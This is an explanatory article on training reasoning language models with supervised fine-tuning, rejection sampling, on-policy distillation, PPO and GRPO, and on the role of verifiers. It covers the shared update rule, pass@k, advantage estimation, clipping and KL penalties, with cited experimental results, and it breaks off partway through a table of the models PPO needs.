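# Training reasoning models with SFT, PPO and GRPO, and the role of the verifier

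## What is being trained when a language model learns to reason?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Mathematics and programming are the usual training material because a computer can easily check the results. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce solutions that a person or another model has written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring solutions become more likely. This algorithm is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The verifier may be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or another language model.

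### Tokens, chains of thought and rewards

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question $q$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of token $o_t$ given the question and the earlier tokens $o_{<t}$ is written $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. To generate text, a computer draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The draws are random, so the same question can lead to a correct solution on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Learning to reason, in this setting, means changing $\theta$ so that correct solutions become more likely.

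Training a model to reason starts from a base model, which has been pre-trained to predict the next token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pre-trained the largest of its six open models on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. A base model can often continue a mathematics problem with something that looks like a solution, but its training favoured likely continuations, whether or not they were correct.

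A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20. The model lists the primes, then adds them one at a time (2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10, 10 + 7 = 17 and so on) to get 77. Each partial sum becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the model doesn't have to do the whole calculation in a single prediction. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly.

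A rollout is one complete solution sampled during training, from the first token to the final answer. The verifier assigns each rollout a number, called the reward. In Lambert's example, a program extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it equals 77. For a programming task, the verifier might run the code and test whether the tenth Fibonacci number is 55. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier can give an outcome reward for the final result or process rewards for each step.

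*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) maps the vocabulary of reinforcement learning onto text. The model is a policy. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, whose only effect is to append that token. With an outcome reward, the score arrives after the last token. A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, and a single 0 at the end does not show where the reasoning went wrong.

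How much a reward of 1 should change the model depends on how hard the problem is for it. If the model already solves the problem every time, another success should change nothing. Algorithms therefore compare the reward with a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would ordinarily get on that problem. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and one succeeds. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, the correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero. GRPO computes its baseline from a group of attempts in roughly this way, while PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial solution.

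### One update rule for all the methods

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, showed that SFT, PPO, GRPO and several related methods share a common form. Each one changes the parameters in the direction

$$
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} GC(q,o,t)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]
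$$

Here $o$ is a solution to question $q$, $|o|$ is its length in tokens, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the question and solution. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the direction to move the parameters to make token $o_t$ more probable at that point in the text. It is multiplied by the gradient coefficient, $GC$. A positive coefficient raises the token's log-probability, a negative one lowers it, and a token with a zero coefficient adds nothing to the update. The formula averages over the tokens of the solution and over many solutions.

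A training method is defined by where the text comes from, what scores it, and how the score becomes the coefficient.

SFT is the simplest case. Its objective is the average log-probability of the tokens in a given solution,

$$
J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim \text{dataset}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]
$$

and differentiating it gives the common form with $GC = 1$ for every token. There is no score at all. Whoever chose the solutions has already done the judging, and a mistaken line in a training solution gets the same push as a brilliant one.

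The other methods in the comparison of Shao and colleagues depart from SFT by degrees:

| Method | Where the text comes from | What scores it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed set of written solutions | Nothing, beyond the choice of solutions | Always 1 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Solutions sampled from the model as it stood after SFT | A check of the final answer | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
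| Online rejection sampling fine-tuning | Solutions sampled from the current model | A check of the final answer | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse solution, sampled from the model after SFT | Human preference, or an answer check in mathematics | Positive for the better solution, negative for the worse; larger when the model leans towards the worse one |
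| PPO | Solutions sampled from the current model | A trained reward model | The advantage, computed with a value model |
| GRPO | A group of solutions to each question, sampled from the current model | A trained reward model | The advantage relative to the group, plus a term that holds the model near a reference copy |

The last term in the GRPO row comes from a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The PPO and GRPO rows assume one update per batch of samples. With several updates per batch, every update after the first uses text from a slightly older version of the model, so both algorithms add a limit on how far each update can go.

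A choice in one column does not determine the others, so you can't tell from the name "GRPO" what kind of verifier supplied the reward. Shao and colleagues scored their GRPO rollouts with a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also used GRPO but replaced that model with fixed rules for reasoning tasks.

The table also shows that the coefficients in SFT and both forms of rejection sampling are never negative. In the example of four attempts with one success, rejection sampling fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct solution and discards the other three, whereas an advantage-based method also lowers the probability of the three failures.

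Shao and colleagues tested some of these differences on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Sampling from the current model instead of the original one made little difference early in training, when the two were nearly identical, but a clear difference later. GRPO also did better than online rejection sampling. They attribute this to its finer coefficients, which vary with the reward and can be negative. That is plausible, but GRPO was also scored by a reward model instead of an answer check, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the coefficients.

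When the text comes from the model itself, a solution that the model never samples cannot receive a coefficient. Clay and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial task, in which the model earned a reward only for producing an exact film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned the task after some 40 steps without progress. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started with about a 0.5% chance never learned it. Because the two models differ in more than their starting odds, the experiments that changed those odds deliberately are more convincing. Reinforcement learning succeeded quickly when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the quotation, and failed when they first suppressed it.

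### Success on one attempt and on many

Since solutions are random draws, one accuracy figure cannot describe a model fully. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled solution is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$
\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k
$$

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%. At a success rate of 0.5%, pass@64 would be about 27%. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per question in their GRPO training runs, so a problem with a 5% success rate would nearly always yield at least one success to reinforce.

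In practice evaluators do not know $p$. They generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$
\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}
$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. With 2 correct out of 10, for instance, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Evaluators compute this for each problem and then average, because models with the same 5% average on single attempts can have very different pass@64 scores. A model that solves every problem 5% of the time has a pass@64 of 96%, while a model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest has a pass@64 of 5%.

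A high pass@k means that at least one of the k sampled solutions is likely to be correct, but a user who wants one answer still has to choose among them. Majority voting (also called consensus or self-consistency) returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. It works poorly on the problem that the model solves in only 5% of attempts. About three of 64 attempts will be correct, and if a common mistake leads to the same wrong number in a fifth of the attempts, that number gets about 13 votes. Best-of-N instead samples $N$ solutions and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. With a perfect verifier, best-of-64 would solve the problem 96% of the time.

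Real verifiers make mistakes, which matter more when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects, accepts every correct solution, and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. The 64 attempts contain about 61 bad solutions. The verifier accepts about three of these along with the three or so correct ones, so roughly half of the solutions it accepts are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues found a similar problem with a trained verifier. Accuracy improved as the verifier chose among more candidates, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They attribute the decline to bad solutions that the verifier happens to score highly.

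OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, has results for all three ways of answering on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. With one sample per problem, o1 averaged 74%. A majority vote over 64 samples raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. All three results used the same model, so the gains came entirely from extra sampling and better selection.

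### From school arithmetic to standard practice

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used their verifier only to select answers. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, trained a second model to predict which were correct, and at test time returned the highest-ranked of 100 candidates. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. At that time, researchers mostly used reinforcement learning to fit language models to human preferences, with a learned reward model and PPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives a short history of the move from there to checked answers. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that it had trained o1's chain of thought by large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek published a method in January 2025. Its researchers applied GRPO with rule-based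 rewards directly to a base model, and pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. By 2026 the approach was standard. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained a separate specialist for each domain, first with SFT and then with GRPO. It used rules or test cases wherever a task allowed them and a language model as judge elsewhere. The *K2-Horizon* team also trained specialists for its largest model by reinforcement learning on verified outcomes, then merged them. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for *GPT-5.6*, a closed model, describes the company's reasoning models as trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

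## What does supervised fine-tuning teach a reasoner?

The loss that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises is the objective from the previous section with its sign reversed. For a single solution it is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})
$$

Each token contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token predicted with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability therefore have the strongest effect on training.

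The SFT loss measures how closely the model matches one particular text. Suppose the training solution to Lambert's prime-number problem adds the primes from smallest to largest. A model that tends to add them from largest to smallest would also reach 77, but its loss would be high. The loss also gives every token the same weight, although few of them affect the answer. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) looked for the tokens that do in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*. The model's task was to judge whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. They swapped a token in its reasoning for a plausible alternative, let the model finish the text several times, and counted how often its final answer changed. Swapping "2024" for "2023" could change the answer, while swapping "company" for "company's" made no real difference. Yet the model was often unsure whether to write "company" or "company's",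 so a token like this can add more to the loss than one that determines the answer.

### Continuing from a mistake

During SFT, the model predicts each token after a prefix copied from the training solution. When it later solves a problem alone, the prefix is whatever it has written so far, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In the prime-number sum, if the model writes 17 + 11 = 27, it has to continue from a line that always ended in 28 in its training data. It may then add the remaining primes correctly and still arrive at 76 instead of 77. The problem gets worse as solutions get longer. A model that makes an unrecoverable error in 1% of its steps will finish a 100-step solution without one only about 37% of the time.

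*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares SFT to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The novice sees excellent moves but rarely reaches the positions in which the grandmaster played them. How much this mismatch matters depends partly on what the training solutions contain. A polished textbook proof has no wrong turns, so it doesn't show how to recover from one.

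### Solutions written by people

Human-written solutions, often called rationales, are expensive. For the study by Pang and colleagues, eight professional annotators wrote rationales for 10,000 pairs of figures, and two financial experts checked them. Another 100,000 pairs had only the correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on each set. Accuracy was about the same (79.2% with rationales, 79.8% with bare answers), but the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches, was higher with rationales (57.6, compared with 52.2), even though that set had a tenth as many examples.

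Pang and colleagues then cut the rationales from 10,000 to 1,000. After SFT alone, F1 on annual reports fell from 59.4 to 49.1. After a further stage of reinforcement learning on the 100,000 bare answers, the gap was less than one point (83.2 against 82.3). They also had another model rewrite a quarter of the 1,000 rationales so that they were wrong but followed the same procedure. This lowered F1 by about two points after SFT but did not lower it after reinforcement learning. They conclude that the rationales mainly taught the procedure: find both figures, work out what each refers to, match up the names, and compare.

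If so, people may not need to write the rationales. Pang and colleagues gave a large reasoning model a description of the procedure and two human-written examples, and had it produce 1,000 rationales. Training on these, followed by reinforcement learning, gave an F1 of 83.6, slightly above the result with 10,000 human rationales. Training on the large model's ordinary chains of thought gave only 79.4. The result applies to tasks where every item follows the same steps. Competition mathematics needs a different strategy for each problem, and they explicitly distinguish it from such tasks, so their experiment does not show that wrong rationales are harmless there.

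Human solutions to harder problems also often leave out reflection and checking, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report. For contrast, the supplement includes a model-written solution that expresses doubt about its formula partway through, goes back over its steps, and ends by substituting the answer into the original expression. Fine-tuning on such text at least gives a model examples of checking.

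### The model's own correct attempts

A model can also supply its own training solutions if something filters them. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, works in rounds:

1. The model attempts every training question, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. A program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed question, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a rationale leading to it. The program keeps the rationales that reach that answer.
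4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning leaves out the hints. In the version that Shao and colleagues describe, the model that came out of SFT writes the solutions, and the SFT loss counts only for the correct ones:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; o\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\mathbb{I}(o)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)\big]
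$$

where $\mathbb{I}(o)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The online version, which pulled ahead late in training in their 2024 comparison, samples from the current model $\pi_\theta$ instead of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$.

All the information in this procedure comes from the filter. Leaving aside the division by length, the average SFT update on a model's own unfiltered samples is zero:

$$
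\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right] = \sum_o \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0
$$

With the filter, the same calculation gives $\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{correct})$, the direction that raises pass@1, so online rejection sampling is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab tested the unfiltered case by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own sampled answers. The average update should have been zero, but the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This is probably because any finite batch differs a little from the model's distribution, so the first updates change the model slightly, and it then trains on text sampled from an earlier version of itself.

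The filter also has unintended effects on the training data. Easy problems dominate unless researchers cap the number of solutions kept per problem. With ten attempts each, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies about nine solutions, while one that it solves 5% of the time supplies half a solution on average. The filter also accepts solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning, and the model is then trained on every line of them.

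### Solutions from a stronger model

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher, usually a larger or more heavily trained model. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows how SFT fits into it. One standard way to measure how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's is the forward KL divergence,

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t\sim\pi_{\text{teacher}}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_t) - \log \pi_\theta(o_t)\right]
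$$

The first logarithm doesn't depend on the student's parameters, so minimising the divergence means minimising the second part, which is the SFT loss on text sampled from the teacher. SFT on a teacher's chains of thought is therefore a low-compute way to approximate the teacher's whole distribution.

DeepSeek's distillation data came from a checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1 that had completed its first stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. They checked correctness with rules where possible, and otherwise with another DeepSeek model that compared the solution with a reference answer. They also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions and other subjects. The mathematics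 solutions averaged about 6,100 tokens.

They then fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on this set, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME was 28.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. GPT-4o, a much larger model not trained to reason at length, scored 9.3%. To see whether a 32-billion-parameter model could get there alone, they also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. The DeepSeek-R1 supplement gives these pass@1 scores:

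| 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The gap is smallest on MATH-500, where both models score near the maximum. The result is a good reason to use distillation when a strong teacher is already available. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the teacher was produced by reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters, and the comparison does not count the compute used for that training. The DeepSeek researchers expect that going beyond existing models will take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

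Imitation was less well regarded in 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues warned that student models could pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. DeepSeek's examples had the advantage of including the full chain of thought, and the reasoning examples had also passed a correctness check.

### Are a thousand examples enough?

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) recounts that two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, got competitive reasoning results from SFT on around a thousand carefully chosen solutions. DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples. LIMA had done something similar to s1 and LIMO for general assistant behaviour in 2023. A thousand solutions cannot contain much mathematics, so the usual interpretation is that the model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and learned from the examples how to use it in long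 chains of reasoning.

Later results support this only in part. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, training on 1,000 rationales was nearly as good as training on 10,000 when reinforcement learning followed, but about ten F1 points worse without it. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a large public set of teacher solutions and found that its AIME score kept rising with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The score reached 60% after 400,000 prompts, and the lab extrapolated that 70% would take about 2 million. So a small set can start a model reasoning, and more data continues to help, but each further gain takes much more data than the last.

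### A teacher that scores the student's own text

On-policy distillation keeps the teacher but lets the student do the writing. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) traces it to two earlier methods, MiniLLM and generalized knowledge distillation. One training step goes as follows. The student writes a solution. The teacher reads it and computes, at every position, the probability that it would have written the same token. The coefficient for that token in the common update rule is then

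$$
GC(q,o,t) = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})
$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the coefficient is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the coefficient is about +0.6. On average, these updates minimise the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$, which averages over the student's tokens instead of the teacher's.

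On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias directly, because the teacher scores solutions that the student itself generates. It also gives feedback on thousands of tokens per solution, whereas an outcome reward gives one number. Thinking Machines Lab shows a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. Without a verifier checking the answer, the teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases. They did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

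On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning or further SFT. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team for a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab started with the model that had scored 60% and reached 70% in about 150 steps. It estimates that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than further SFT, though the SFT figure is based on the extrapolated 2 million prompts, not an actual run.

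In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes, so it can't reward a useful line that the student never produces. Training therefore usually begins with SFT on the teacher's text, which can introduce such lines. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026) reports earlier findings that the teacher must be compatible with the student and must also know something that the student does not. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that the teacher's signal is reliable on solutions that are going wrong but noisy on those already going right. The same paper also describes self-distillation, in which the student acts as its own teacher by scoring its text after seeing extra material, such as a correct solution, that it won't have at test time.

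### Where it has replaced plain SFT

In 2026 developers adopted on-policy distillation mainly to merge several specialist models into one. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change at DeepSeek. For V3.2, in December 2025, the company trained six specialists with reinforcement learning and merged them through SFT on their solutions. For V4, in April 2026, it merged more than ten specialists through on-policy distillation. Xiaomi had already used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash in January, and NVIDIA later used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Microsoft, however, still used SFT to merge the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, released in June.

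*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Xiaomi, compares several methods of merging specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, all trained from one 30-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 matches the specialists, on-policy distillation scored 0.94 and SFT on the specialists' solutions scored 0.82. Most of the difference came from software engineering, where a task involves a long series of actions. SFT recovered 65% of the specialist's gain there, and on-policy distillation recovered about 95%. The two methods were level on the 2025 AIME.

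In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) doubt that the method itself explains such gaps. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and trained SFT only on successful solutions. Both choices mattered a great deal, and the learning rate alone moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, SFT and on-policy distillation then recovered nearly the same share of the specialists' gains, including on tasks with many steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours in training as SFT, not counting the one-time generation of the specialists' solutions.

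Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons. On-policy distillation beat SFT by 5.5 to 34.3 points in the original papers, but by only 0.1 to 2.8 points in the repeats. This is strong evidence that weak SFT baselines inflated the published gains, though they did not test the largest models. In their main experiments, the teachers also started from the same checkpoint as the student, so the teachers' solutions probably resembled the student's own more than an unrelated model's would, which should make exposure bias milder.

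When a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned three interactive tasks from 8-billion-parameter specialists, SFT recovered 99% of the specialists' gains and on-policy distillation recovered 73%. But on benchmarks outside those tasks, the SFT student scored 14.8 points below its starting model, while the student trained by on-policy distillation scored 3.3 points below.

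## How does PPO turn a reward into better reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward has to turn one number into an update for every token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does this using a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial solution.

### From one reward to an update for every token

Each token is a decision, and the verifier's score $R$, usually 1 or 0, arrives only at the last one. Let $s_t$ stand for the question and everything written before token $o_t$. Training should raise the average reward,

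$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[R(o)] = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,R(o)
$$

The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Differentiating therefore gives the policy gradient:

$$
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(o)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)\right]
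$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, this update is the same as online rejection sampling. It is correct on average but noisy, because the useless tokens in a correct solution get as much credit as the decisive ones.

Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. As long as the baseline depends only on the text before the token, it leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples has an average update of zero. The reward minus a good baseline is an estimate of the advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better token $o_t$ is than the model's average choice at that point:

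$$
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)\right]
$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) write in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, so PPO has to estimate it.

### The probability ratio and the clip

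Generating solutions takes a lot of compute, so PPO uses each batch for several updates, all but the first on text from a slightly older model. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) handle this with the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the old model sampled it:

$$
\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid s_t)}
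$$

PPO then maximises

$$
L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]
$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. A common choice is $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.2 when the model sampled it and has 0.3 now, so the ratio is 1.5. If its advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If its advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still depends on the ratio, so the update keeps lowering the probability, as it should for a bad token that has become more likely. At a ratio of 0.5, a token with a negative advantage no longer contributes to the gradient,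 while one with a positive advantage still does.

A token's ratio can still move past 1.2 despite the clip, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens also change it. The clip nevertheless made a large difference in the original experiments on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, PPO scored 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. The best version with a penalty instead of the clip scored 0.74.

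### The value model

The value model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the layer that outputs token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number, $V_\phi(s_t)$. Its training loss is the squared difference between that number and the reward that the solution eventually received:

$$
\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t \left(V_\phi(s_t) - R(o)\right)^2\right]
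$$

The value model's target is 1 at every position in a correct solution and 0 at every position in a wrong one. The model can still learn intermediate values. If 100 solutions begin with similar text and 30 of them turn out correct, predicting 0.3 after that text gives the lowest squared error.

The change in predicted success from one token to the next is called the temporal-difference error,

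$$
\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)
$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Training on reasoning normally sets $\gamma = 1$, meaning no discount. At the last token, $T$, there is no next state, so $\delta_T = R - V_\phi(s_T)$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors from the current token to the end:

$$
\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}
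$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later errors count. The table shows a wrong solution with three steps, treating each step as one token. The predicted chance of success starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after a good first step, and falls to 0.2 after a mistake.

| Step | Error $\delta_t$ | Advantage at $\lambda=0$ | Advantage at $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage at $\lambda=1$ |
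|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 2 (mistake) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.79 | −0.8 |
| 3 (wrong answer) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the good first step gets a positive advantage even though the solution failed, but this is correct only if the value model's predictions are accurate. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out and the advantage is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$. The first step then gets a negative advantage because of a later mistake, but this noise averages out over many solutions. Errors in the value model do not bias this estimate.

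### Why λ matters in long solutions

Only the last error, $\delta_T$, contains the verifier's reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, its weight in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and at 1,000 steps the weight is effectively zero. The advantages in most of a long chain of thought therefore come almost entirely from the value model's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the last error has full weight at every token.

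Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the default of 0.95 to robot simulations and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and their sum is noisy. Here, the model instead receives a single reward at the end. In *DeepSeek-R1*'s comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 but came close to it at 1.0. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, also found that learning was faster and steadier at 1.0, while the reward and the length of the solutions fluctuated at 0.95.

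### The KL penalty

The clip limits how far the reasoner moves from the model that wrote the current batch. Over thousands of batches it can still drift a long way from where it started. PPO for language models therefore often adds a KL penalty relative to a reference model, usually the reasoner as it stood after SFT. The traditional place for it is in the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss. A common per-token form is

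$$
r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid s_t)}
$$

with the verifier's score added at the last token. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because PPO maximises the sum of these rewards, a longer solution accumulates a larger total KL penalty, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may discourage long solutions. If the penalty averages 0.0001 per token, a 1,000-token solution loses 0.1 and a 10,000-token solution loses 1.0, the full reward for a correct answer. Hu and colleagues got the best scores and the longest solutions with no KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues also set it to zero, reasoning that a model can't exploit a rule-based answer check the way it can exploit a learned reward model.

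### One training iteration, and the models it needs

1. The reasoner writes a batch of solutions, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The verifier scores each solution.
3. The value model predicts the chance of success at every token. If there is a KL penalty, the reference model computes its own probability for each token.
4. The program computes the advantages with GAE.
5. The program updates the reasoner with the clipped objective and the value model with its squared-error loss, often several times, and then discards the batch.

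The number of updates in the last step varies widely. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) made 16 updates from each batch of 512 solutions. Hu and colleagues updated the reasoner once per batch and the value model 12 times. With a single update, the ratio is still 1 when the program computes the gradient, so the clip has no effect.

The full version of PPO needs up to four models:

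| Model | What it does | Does its training continue? | When developers can omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | Writes the solutions | Yes | Never |
| Value model | Predicts success from partial solutions | Yes | When another baseline replaces it |
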